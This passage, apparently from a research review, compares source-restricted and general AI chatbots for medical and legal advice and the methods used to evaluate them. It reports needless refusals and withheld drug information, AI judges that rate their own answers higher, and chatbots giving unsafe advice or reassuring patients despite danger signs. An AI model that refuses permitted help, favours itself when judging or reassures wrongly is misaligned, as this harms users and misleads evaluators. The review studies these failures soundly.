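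Most of the examples came from news stories and Reddit, where people tend to report bad experiences, and only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves. The setting also matters, since people who confide in a chatbot for months may feel a refusal as the loss of a friend, while someone checking a drug interaction is more likely to be annoyed. For most medical and legal questions, the lack of an answer probably does more harm than the tone of the refusal.

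### Referrals that come with an answer

Current models usually answer the question and also refer the user elsewhere. For *Curbside Chatbots* (November 2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues collected 35,055 responses from 41 models. They wrote 19 mental health cases in three versions, as if from a clinician, a family caregiver or the patient, and asked five questions about each, such as what the model would recommend.

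A judging model classified 85% of responses as advising the user to see a professional. The share was 95% for patients and caregivers and 66% for clinicians. These figures may be too high, since in one sample human coders found such advice in 74% of responses and the judging model in 85%. Only 11% of responses included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice. Of the 41 models, 21 included one in less than 2% of responses, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%.

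The average response also named about 14 treatments, services or other resources, so "see a professional" was usually an addition to other advice. Adding it puts little burden on the user and helps if she can follow it.

Patients sometimes got less advice than clinicians did. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, models suggested the drug in 92% of responses to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. The figure for patients rose to 79% when they asked specifically about medicines.

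A patient who doesn't know that a drug exists is unlikely to ask about it, and she can't tell from the reply that the model has omitted anything. A developer could argue that only a prescriber can supply the drug and that most responses point the patient towards one, but this defence works only for patients who can get an appointment.

### What a good refusal contains

Some questions will still have no supported answer, and then the wording of the refusal decides how much the user loses. A bare refusal says only that the system can't help, perhaps with "see a doctor" attached. A better one says what is missing, flags anything that would make the matter urgent, and names a next step. For the two running questions, it could contain the following:

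| | Ibuprofen with a tablet that no approved source covers | 14 days' notice in a country outside the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't give medical advice. See a doctor." | "I can't give legal advice. See a lawyer." |
| What is missing | The sources don't cover this tablet, so they can't settle whether ibuprofen is safe with it | The collection has no housing law for this country |
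| What is urgent | Swelling of the face or trouble breathing after a dose | A landlord who is changing the locks, or a court hearing this week |
| Next step | Show both packets to a pharmacist before taking any ibuprofen | Take the notice to a named free advice service before it runs out |

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies, which found that users rate brief or unexplained refusals worse than replies that inform or redirect them. These studies measured opinions of the replies, so they don't show whether anyone reached help sooner.

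The reason a system gives for declining matters because it can imply that the user is at fault. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which blames the user. That may be fair when someone asks for help with a crime, but a patient asking about ibuprofen has done nothing wrong. The users Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred refusals that cited the system's own limits. One praised the companion app Replika for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. A source-restricted system can truthfully give this kind of reason if it has correctly identified why it can't answer. RefusalBench showed that models often report missing information when the question is only ambiguous. A clarifying question is the better reply in that case.

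Urgent warnings work only if people take them seriously. The man who had asked about alcohol compared chatbot refusals to the painkiller label that tells anyone with a three-day headache to seek medical help. He thought almost nobody follows that advice. A warning tied to particular signs is harder to dismiss. One professional described how clinicians judge the risk of suicide step by step. They ask whether the person has a plan, the means to carry it out and a history of attempts, and they raise the level of help with each answer. Warnings also need their own approved sources. A leaflet on the signs of a severe drug reaction can support a warning even when no leaflet covers the user's tablets.

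The next step has to be one the user can take. Half of AdviceUK's responding members are turning people away, so a single named service may be full and a second option is worth including. One professional suggested asking people in crisis which of two helplines they would be more likely to use, because choosing gives them some control and may prompt them to act. California's SB 243, however, requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and Tang and colleagues warn that such rules may encourage standard wording that is easy to defend in court but ignores the person's situation.

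The consumer organisation Which? reports that the chatbot on GOV.UK, the British government's website, avoids direct legal or financial advice when a question depends on the user's own circumstances. Asked who will win the World Cup, it says that it can't answer and invites another question. That response is fine for a football question, but it wouldn't help a tenant who has been given notice and needs to know what to do. The chatbot also doesn't translate its answers, because the government can't yet guarantee their accuracy, so people who read little English miss answers that the collection contains.

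### Caddy: a supervisor instead of a refusal

When a system's confidence is too low to answer the public, it can pass its draft to someone who can check it. Citizens Advice in Greater Manchester built a tool called Caddy on this principle and developed it further with the UK government's AI team. *Building Caddy* (2025), published by SCVO, Scotland's umbrella body for charities, describes the process. A client talks to an adviser, who enters the question into Caddy, which drafts an answer from trusted sources such as GOV.UK and AdviserNet. A supervisor reviews the draft, and the adviser uses the approved version to help the client, who never deals with the AI directly.

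In a randomised trial of Caddy, an AI assistant that drafts answers for advisers, 80% of drafts could go to advisers unchanged, according to *Caddy*, a page from the UK's technology department (DSIT). UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results come from more than 1,000 calls. An approved answer took about four minutes, down from ten, according to Stanford Law School. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem.

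With Caddy, the supervisor can correct flawed drafts like the remaining 20%, and the client can get the corrected answer in a few minutes. A chatbot that sent every draft straight to the public would have passed on those flawed answers, and one with a filter strict enough to stop them all would almost certainly have held back many good answers too.

These are early results from the organisations that built and promoted the tool, and a supervisor's approval doesn't prove that an answer is right. Wu and colleagues note that people are more likely to accept a system's errors when it is usually accurate, so a supervisor who has approved four good drafts in a row may skim the fifth. Supervisor review also satisfies rules on who may give advice. According to SCVO, Caddy fits the UK's accreditation scheme for immigration advisers because a supervisor in an accredited organisation validates every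 answer.

Caddy can help only people who reach an adviser. If it saves advisers time, their offices can see more clients, but it does nothing for a tenant who needs help at midnight or for people a full office turns away. A developer without trained advisers on staff can't copy it.

The supervisors' time also limits how far Caddy can grow. By mid-2026, more than 40 local Citizens Advice offices used it and over 70 more were waiting for it. In 2025 SCVO reported plans to approve consistently correct answers automatically, and *Building better frontline services* now describes human checks "when needed". Caddy therefore has to select which drafts a person should see, which is the same decision a chatbot makes about whether to decline. If Caddy sends a draft for an unnecessary check, though, the client still gets an answer after waiting a few minutes.

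## Whether restricted systems answer better than unrestricted ones

A restricted system withholds some answers, so it is worth using only if the answers it gives are better. The fairest test is to give one model different sources and change nothing else. Researchers at Japan's National Cancer Center ran such a test in 2024. Most other comparisons are between finished products, and their results conflict.

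### One model with three sets of sources

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, built six chatbots, three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and three on its GPT-3.5. For each model, one chatbot searched the Cancer Information Service website, one used the top ten Google results, and one answered without documents. The standard prompt told the chatbots to admit when they didn't know an answer and not to make one up.

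The team asked each chatbot 62 questions in Japanese, written as a member of the public might ask them. The centre's website covered 31 of the questions but not the other 31, which reflected common concerns on Yahoo! Answers. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect information or claims without evidence that could cause medical harm. The team put vague replies in a separate category.

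| Sources | Model | Covered questions answered | Uncovered questions answered | Hallucinations, covered | Hallucinations, uncovered | Share of all answers hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre's website | GPT-4 | 22 of 31 | 0 of 31 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Centre's website | GPT-3.5 | 30 of 31 | 0 of 31 | 2 | – | 7% |
| Google | GPT-4 | 14 of 31 | 16 of 31 | 2 | 6 | 27% |
| Google | GPT-3.5 | 28 of 31 | 22 of 31 | 3 | 11 | 28% |
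| None | GPT-4 | 31 of 31 | 31 of 31 | 12 | 11 | 37% |
| None | GPT-3.5 | 31 of 31 | 31 of 31 | 15 | 10 | 40% |

The last column shows hallucinations as a share of answers given. The paper's own percentages are shares of questions asked, which makes a chatbot that often declines look more reliable than it is. On the uncovered questions, for example, the paper reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 19% with Google and 35% from memory. But with Google, GPT-4 answered only 16 of those questions, and six of those answers contained hallucinations, or 38%. Google made GPT-4 answer fewer of these questions but did not make its answers more reliable.

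Google seemed to help on the covered questions, where GPT-4 hallucinated in 2 of 14 answers when it used Google, compared with 12 of 31 when it answered from memory. The researchers did not check the pages Google returned, so some of the errors may have come from the pages rather than the model.

GPT-4 made no errors on the 22 questions it answered using the centre's website, but by the rule of three, that is too few questions to rule out a true error rate of up to about 14%. It also declined nine covered questions, all of which could have been among the 12 that GPT-4 got wrong when working from memory. If so, the version working from memory made only three errors on the 22 questions that the restricted version answered.

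The GPT-3.5 results support restriction more strongly, because that chatbot declined only one covered question. It hallucinated in 2 of 30 answers when it used the centre's website and in 15 of 31 when it answered from memory. Across both models, Nishisako and colleagues estimate that the odds of a hallucination were 9.4 times as high with Google as with the centre's website, though the plausible range is 1.2 to 17.5.

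One person classified most of the responses and consulted a physician with long experience of cancer information about doubtful cases. About a third of the hallucinations were confident claims that lacked medical evidence. Classifying such claims as hallucinations takes more judgement than identifying a nonexistent hospital.

### What the Japanese chatbots withheld

The restricted GPT-4 chatbot declined 9 of the 31 questions that its source covered, a false abstention rate of 29%. Nishisako and colleagues suggest that the search or the structure of the database may have caused this. But the GPT-3.5 chatbot used the same database and answered 30 of the 31, so GPT-4's greater tendency to decline probably contributed.

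Of the 116 responses that gave no answer, only 18 offered anything further, such as a place to ask. For example, someone in Sapporo asked which hospital to choose for a friend with bile duct cancer. The restricted GPT-4 chatbot replied that its source text had no information about hospitals in that part of the city. The restricted GPT-3.5 chatbot said the same but suggested a cancer support centre whose staff could help find an experienced hospital. When answering without a source text, both models listed hospitals, including one whose name the researchers could not match to a real hospital.

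Another question was which mushroom works best against cancer. GPT-4, answering from memory, and both Google chatbots named turkey tail, for which the researchers found no good evidence. A useful reply would have corrected the question's premise, but a restricted system can do that only if its collection includes a page on unproven remedies. Nishisako and colleagues suggest adding standard replies that explain when evidence is lacking.

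Whether users benefit overall depends on how much a refusal harms them. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a wrong answer causes 10 units of harm, while a refusal causes 2 for someone with other help and 6 for someone without. Over all 62 questions, GPT-4 restricted to the centre's website causes 80 units of harm for the person with other help, compared with 230 for GPT-4 answering from memory. For the person without other help, the totals are 240 and 230, so the restricted chatbot is slightly worse even though it makes no errors.

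That second result depends on the mix of questions. The researchers deliberately made half of them questions the website did not cover, so the chatbot's answer rate of 36% does not estimate how often it would help real users. If the website covered more than about 54% of a person's questions, the restricted chatbot would be better even for someone with no other help. Both models are also old, and a current model would probably make fewer errors when answering from memory and might decline fewer questions that the website covers.

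### Curated tools against frontier models

Three comparisons published in 2026 tested curated medical tools against *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The frontier models did better in two of them, and OpenEvidence, one of the curated tools, did better in the third.

Eric Oermann and colleagues at the NYU Langone medical centre found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all general-purpose models, outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on both public tests and physicians' questions. As Spichak recounts, the researchers began with 500 questions from two public tests, HealthBench and MedQA, and a panel of three AI models assessed the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the general-purpose models had trained on the answers to such questions. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians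 from a pool of 12 rated each response without knowing which system had written it.

The vendors objected to the study. OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract it and called the use of the public tests an obvious case of data contamination. It also claimed that the researchers had produced the paper after OpenEvidence refused them access to its software for an in-house medical AI. UpToDate said that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. Oermann replied that his team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

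The contamination objection applies to the public tests but not to the 100 new questions, which two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, considered the most compelling part of the study. UpToDate's complaint about reproducibility is stronger, because the researchers released the scoring guide but only a sample of the questions.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Their test, Real-POCQi, has 620 questions that US physicians asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, lightly reworded to protect privacy. The 149 physicians who judged the answers compared them in pairs, on topics in their own specialty, without knowing which system wrote which. The competitors were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search turned on.

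The main measure was the *win difference*, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources. These scores rank the answers but do not measure how many were wrong, because a rater could prefer the better of two correct answers or the less harmful of two bad ones. When Feng and colleagues counted only verdicts of "much better", OpenEvidence's score on accuracy fell to about +10.

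The third study, *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller. It compared treatment plans that ChatGPT-5 Thinking, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed produced for 20 fictitious patients in August and September 2025. Prof. Valmed is a German retrieval-based tool certified in the EU as a medical device. Seven breast cancer specialists from different German university hospitals ranked the plans blind, and ChatGPT came first in 135 of 140 rankings. On a five-point scale for safety, ChatGPT averaged 4.4, compared with 2.9 for OpenEvidence and 2.6 for Prof. Valmed.

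### Why the comparisons disagree

According to Feng and colleagues, Oermann's team took its 100 questions from a hospital's ChatGPT service, while the Real-POCQi questions came from OpenEvidence's own users. Each side therefore won on questions doctors had chosen to send to it. This cannot fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also led on 187 questions from HealthBench, a test OpenAI created. Its lead on accuracy was smaller there, at +14.

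The tasks also differed. Many Real-POCQi questions are quick lookups, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a mass, and a guideline often answers them directly. A breast cancer plan has to take into account a patient's age, tumour type, earlier surgery and family history. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, found that OpenEvidence did best in structured situations where guidelines apply, and that its accuracy varied in complex ones. The review also found interpretation errors in answers with accurate citations. But the German specialists rated more than half of their cases easy or very easy, so difficulty alone does not explain ChatGPT's lead.

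Longer answers tended to win. ChatGPT-5 Thinking wrote 927 words on average in the breast cancer study, more than twice as many as either specialised tool. In Real-POCQi, GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its pairings and finished last, but its win difference on accuracy rose to +2 when its answer was longer. Longer answers may win because they contain more of what a doctor needs, or only because they look more thorough. Length explains only part of OpenEvidence's lead, since its win difference on accuracy was still +17 when its answer was shorter.

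Presentation can also affect ratings. Ghassemi told Spichak that frontier models get higher overall ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. Freudenberg and colleagues removed all citations, one of the main things a curated tool offers, to hide each tool's identity. They also showed the three plans in the same order for every patient, so raters may have come to expect the best one in a particular position.

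The studies also used different raters. Oermann's 12 physicians worked at one institution, and Feng and colleagues say there is no sign that Oermann's team matched them to questions by specialty. Feng's 149 physicians came from 36 states and were matched by specialty, but they were the 1.2% of 12,000 invited physicians who completed the survey. About half had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders gave the tool +34 on accuracy and the others gave it +23, so familiarity may have raised its scores but did not produce the result.

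AI judges have a different bias, toward their own answers. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer the Real-POCQi questions and then rank all eight answers without names attached. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Giving the judges scoring criteria did not remove the bias. An AI panel that includes the models under test could therefore skew the result, though it would not necessarily change the winner. When Feng and colleagues repeated their comparisons with AI judges, the judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, even though GPT-5.5 rated its own answers generously.

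Funding could also have influenced the results. OpenEvidence helped plan Real-POCQi's data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the paper's authors works for the company, and one of them analysed the results without knowing which system had produced which answers. The team has published the questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders can check the analysis, but they can't check whether a different survey would have recruited different physicians.

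None of the three studies scored a refusal separately from a poor answer. A physician who compares a full answer with "the sources do not settle this" will usually prefer the full answer, and the refusal also loses points for completeness. The prompt in the breast cancer study asked for one treatment plan per patient, so declining could only hurt a tool's score, and withholding ten unsafe plans would have earned it little credit.

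The larger problem is that these studies compare products that differ in more than their sources. OpenEvidence and ChatGPT also differ in their underlying models, search software, instructions, layout and time spent on each answer. ChatGPT-5 Thinking took 159 seconds per breast cancer case, while OpenEvidence took nine. If OpenEvidence had run a stronger model for longer on the same documents, it might have outperformed ChatGPT. If the general-purpose models in Real-POCQi had received more careful instructions, they might have closed the gap, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

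The same problem affects two results described earlier: the low rates of potential severe harm among clinical RAG tools in the NOHARM test, and the legal research tools' advantage over GPT-4 in the Stanford test. These studies can all help a hospital or law firm choose a product, but they cannot show how much of a product's performance comes from restricting its sources.

### Two systems built on one collection

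AboutHerbsAI is closer to strict source-restricted answering. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York built it on its own database of herbs and supplements to help clinicians advise cancer patients. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026) asked it and nine general-purpose models five questions about each of 26 herbs and supplements. Three reviewers rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

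AboutHerbsAI scored 24 out of 26 for correctness, while the best general-purpose models scored 16. Its answers were also more often relevant. It scored 22 for completeness, about the same as the best of the others, which scored 23.

The general-purpose models were already old when the team tested them. GPT-3.5, from 2023, tied for first among them on correctness with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores may reflect more than what each model knew. Every question concerned a herb in the database, so the result shows that a good reference work helps when it contains the answer, but the test didn't measure what users lose when it doesn't. Hou and colleagues also warn that the system may struggle with vague or everyday wording and will miss evidence newer than the database.

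GOV.UK Chat, the government chatbot, has received a much wider range of questions, from real users. It draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reported that an early version was not accurate enough for a government site and produced a few hallucinations. Two later pilots collected about 26,000 questions from more than 10,000 people. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that accuracy has since risen from 76% to 90% and that the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

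If both percentages applied to the same questions, about 79% of in-scope questions would get an accurate answer, 9% an inaccurate one and 12% no answer. "Inaccurate" is a strict label, since it often means that the chatbot answered only part of a question. Part of the improvement came from reducing false abstentions. In the website pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, so the team enabled the chatbot to ask what they meant.

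The Government Digital Service also says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. That would be good evidence for restriction, but the Government Digital Service hasn't named the other assistants or published their scores.

An outside test in May 2026 had less favourable results. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, put common tax questions to the chatbot. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that it handled a question about bank interest well, but said that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

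Another person, with a pension of £33,000, asked whether they had to repay a winter fuel payment. The chatbot's answer began with "No". But people must repay if their total taxable income is over £35,000, so someone with this pension and £3,000 of other taxable income would have to repay. The answer also suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but a hurried reader might stop at the first word. The chatbot should have asked whether the pension was the person's only income.

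LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below 90%, though it tried only a few questions. The errors LITRG described resemble those of MyCity and the legal research tools.

### What stronger models change

Unrestricted systems have become much stronger since the Japanese study. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, which asks questions and orders tests before it gives a diagnosis. On difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

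The news site TechCrunch criticized the comparison with physicians because specialists or a team would handle cases this hard in a hospital, according to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston are now preparing to study the system with real patients.

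Even so, the result shows a limit of source-restricted answering, because no approved document states what is wrong with a particular patient. A guideline can list the signs of a disease, but someone has to choose the next test and weigh the results against other explanations. Physicians with textbooks and internet search got 36% of the hard cases right, and those without got 22%, so sources helped but did not remove most of the difficulty. A system that stated only what its sources establish would have to decline many of these cases, including some that MAI-DxO got right.

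Users also lose more from a refusal of an ordinary question when the model is stronger. In the Japanese study, GPT-4 working from memory avoided hallucination on 20 of the 31 questions that the centre's website didn't cover, or 65%. That is below the earlier threshold of 0.8 for someone who can easily get help elsewhere, but above the threshold of 0.4 for someone who can't. A model that was right on 90% of such questions would serve both people better than a refusal. The developer would have to measure that accuracy on the kinds of question that users ask, since a high score on hospital cases shows little about accuracy on supplements or tax.

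The study of diagnosis does not compare a restricted system with an unrestricted one either. A strong model could work from approved sources when they answer the question and reason more freely when they don't, as long as it tells the user which it is doing. GOV.UK Chat is more cautious and, when GOV.UK has no complete answer, gives a partial one and points to the closest guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

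### What restriction still offers

Restriction can make answers easier to check. A third of the physicians in Real-POCQi saw answers with their citations, and among them OpenEvidence's lead on ease of checking was +60, compared with +26 among those who saw only text. Its lead on source quality was also larger with citations, at +59 compared with +39. However, these ratings are impressions: the median physician spent about two minutes on each comparison, too little time to read many of the cited papers. Physicians who rated the same pair also agreed only slightly better than chance about which answer was easier to verify.

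General-purpose models with web search can also cite sources, but they differ from restricted systems in who chose the documents. The Japanese study suggests that this matters, since GPT-4 with Google hallucinated in 8 of 30 answers although it had real web pages to work from. A link to the National Cancer Center takes a patient to a page that medical professionals wrote and reviewed, while a link from a general search may lead to an advertisement for an unapproved treatment.

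Restriction also gives the operator control over updates, as described earlier. GOV.UK Chat's software ranks current guidance higher in search results, whereas a general-purpose model with web search might find a news story with an out-of-date winter fuel threshold.

That control covers the documents but not how the model uses them. The Government Digital Service says it cannot write fixes for individual questions, because the chatbot covers too many pages and every improvement has to work across all of them. If the guidance on gifts is already correct, editing it may not stop the chatbot from telling people they can give away a house tax-free.

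## How harm to users is measured

The wrong answer that GOV.UK Chat gave about capital gains tax harms someone only if they act on it. They might ask an accountant first, or decide to keep the house. Almost every study of AI advice measures something that comes before the user acts, such as an error in the answer. Harm from a refusal is even harder to observe.

The table lists the main methods, starting with the one furthest from actual harm.

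| Method | What it records | How it treats a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Expert audit | Faults in single answers | As safe or as a fault, depending on the definitions |
| Rubric benchmark | Points for what doctors wanted in the answer | Gives credit only where the doctors wanted caution |
| Triage test | Whether the advice is urgent enough | Often doesn't allow one |
| Experiment with users | What people conclude or choose | Could compare it with an answer, but rarely does |
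| Incident report | Harm that someone noticed and traced to a chatbot | Almost never includes one |

### Expert audits of answers

In an expert audit, specialists read a chatbot's answers and mark the faulty ones. For a study in *BMJ Open*, researchers audited Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025, asking each one 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if a lay user who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment. Half of the 250 answers were problematic, and 20% were highly problematic, according to the journal's publisher, BMJ Group.

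Those figures don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose subjects that already attract misinformation and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards it. They accept that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers.

Meta AI declined two questions, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, and the other chatbots declined none. The audit therefore shows how chatbots that almost never decline handle difficult questions, but not whether users would have been better off with a refusal. Its definition of a problematic answer also favours refusals, because a refusal can't steer anyone to a useless treatment. A chatbot that declined all 50 questions would probably have had no problematic answers.

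Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) used more ordinary questions in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. Their HealthAdvice test has 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" In late 2024 the researchers put these to four public chatbots and collected 888 answers. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer rated 22% to 43% of answers as problematic, depending on the chatbot, and 5% to 13% as unsafe, meaning that some part of the answer could harm a patient who acted on it.

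HealthAdvice counts some harms of omission by also rating an answer as problematic if it left out something critical or failed to ask a necessary question. Failing to ask was the most common fault. All four chatbots did badly on what to do about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right answer depends on how far along the pregnancy is. More than one chatbot suggested giving water to constipated or ill babies, which can kill a young infant. An approved leaflet on infant feeding could prevent that error, but only if the system first found out the child's age.

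Only one physician judged each answer, so the study can't show how often physicians would have disagreed. Draelos and colleagues estimate that if 43 million patients in the United States ask chatbots a medical question each month, a 5% rate of unsafe answers would mean more than 2 million of them. This is an estimate of unsafe answers, not injured people, and it assumes that the test questions are typical. The researchers also note that nobody knows how often physicians' own answers are unsafe, but expect the rate to be far lower.

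The closest legal audit, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), measures whether chatbots do work reserved for lawyers. It took 65 cases in which a US court had ruled on unauthorised practice of law and turned each into a user's story followed by three requests for help. Twenty-three models released since 2023 produced 26,910 responses, and software classed 58.4% of them as unauthorised practice. This figure is a poor measure of harm because a chatbot that gave flawless advice every time would score 100%.

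In the smaller but more useful part of the study, four attorneys read 40 of the conversations, containing 120 responses, and found advice that was incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous. In immigration cases, some suggested steps would have made migrants more visible to officials seeking to deport them. The attorneys' main complaint was that the chatbots didn't ask for essential facts. This was also the most common fault in HealthAdvice, and restricting a system to better sources would not fix it.

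### Rubric benchmarks

A *rubric* is a list of things that an answer should or shouldn't contain, each worth a number of points. OpenAI's HealthBench applies rubrics written by physicians to 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench drew on 262 physicians across 60 countries. A model marks each item, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

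An invented rubric for the ibuprofen question shows how this kind of scoring treats caution:

| Item | Points | "Yes, that's fine" | "I can't give medical advice. See a doctor." | Asks which tablets, warns about the kidneys, suggests a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which tablets the user takes | +5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Says that some combinations can damage the kidneys | +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Suggests a pharmacist or doctor | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
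| Says ibuprofen is safe without knowing the tablets | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 10 | | −6 | 2 | 10 |

The bare refusal scores higher than the dangerous answer but far lower than the clarifying question. A rubric can therefore distinguish useful caution from an unhelpful refusal, which a count of bad answers cannot do. *Health-SCORE* (2026) lists seeking context and responding under uncertainty among HealthBench's seven themes. In an example of hedging from *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a user demands a definitive cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. DR. INFO, a medical assistant, declines to name a cause, lists some possibilities and explains how to assess a headache.

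Physicians don't always agree on what a good response is. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied. Genuine medical ambiguity made no difference to the odds. So the physicians who set the standard agree less in cases where a system should ask a question before answering.

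Rubrics also miss dangerous errors that their writers didn't anticipate. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers by OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose. Clinicians reviewed a sample of these pairs, and in about 80% of the reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, both versions most often got the same score. If a tie counts as half a win, the original answer won about 60% of the time on HealthBench, compared with 50% for guessing.

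HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 queries from clinicians described in *InclusionMed* (2026), did little better than guessing at detecting planted errors. Its rubrics have about two items per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on it, while physicians' written answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Because the benchmark detects errors so poorly, this lead is weak evidence that the tool is safer than a doctor.

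Rubric-based tests put a source-restricted system at a disadvantage. It gains nothing by leaving out a false dose that no rubric item mentions, but it loses points for every expected item that its sources don't cover. Checking claims against documents could partly correct this. When Farrow and colleagues checked answers against search results, they caught about 78% of a sample of planted errors that the rubrics had missed. But the check also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and they didn't establish how many of the flagged claims were wrong.

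### AI models as judges

Large benchmarks depend on AI judges because doctors' time is expensive. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used them to identify appropriately cautious replies. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply. The judges passed a reply if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question.

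Four AI judges passed between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 replies. One independent clinician passed 52% and the other 70%. The judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician but not consistently more lenient than the other. Afrasyab's method also has flaws, since it often cut messages off mid-word and left 14 of the 33 prompts behind the sample answerable. But the gap between the judges and the clinicians' majority verdict was wider on the replies where something clinically relevant really was missing.

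A lenient judge makes a system that rarely declines look safer than it is. Judges also tended to favour models from their own company, even after Afrasyab adjusted for general leniency. For GPT-5.5 the advantage was about ten percentage points, enough to change which model appeared least likely to give an overconfident answer.

Using several judges reduces the influence of each one but does not ensure that their combined score is correct. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), five open models scored 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm, including misinformation, loss of privacy and needless cost. Gemma 3's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the panel's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder's scores for misinformation were less than half the average. Taking the median limits the effect of such differences, but if most of the judges miss the danger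 of adding ibuprofen to ramipril and a diuretic, the median score will not reflect it.

AI judges are more reliable on narrow tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one study in which they agreed closely with people about summaries of clinical text, and another in which their ratings of real cases differed substantially from those of more than 400 physicians. A developer could use AI judges to match answers to steps that doctors have already rated, as the NOHARM test did, and have doctors decide whether a refusal was justified.

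### Triage tests

*Triage* means deciding how urgently someone needs care. A triage test comes closer to measuring harm than a rubric does, because it scores the advice that most directly determines what a patient does next. It also counts both overestimates and underestimates of urgency as errors, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would miss no emergencies but would be marked wrong for every patient who needed less urgent care.

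OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it for *Nature Medicine* with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or access to transport. Three physicians had independently set the right level of urgency for each case. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that, among the 960 responses, the tool's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies and too urgent in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that the tool did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes. In other cases, its explanation often identified a dangerous sign, but the tool still reassured the patient.

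The study also found that patients with suicidal thoughts were less likely to receive crisis help if they had named a method. A clinician would treat a named method as a sign of greater danger.

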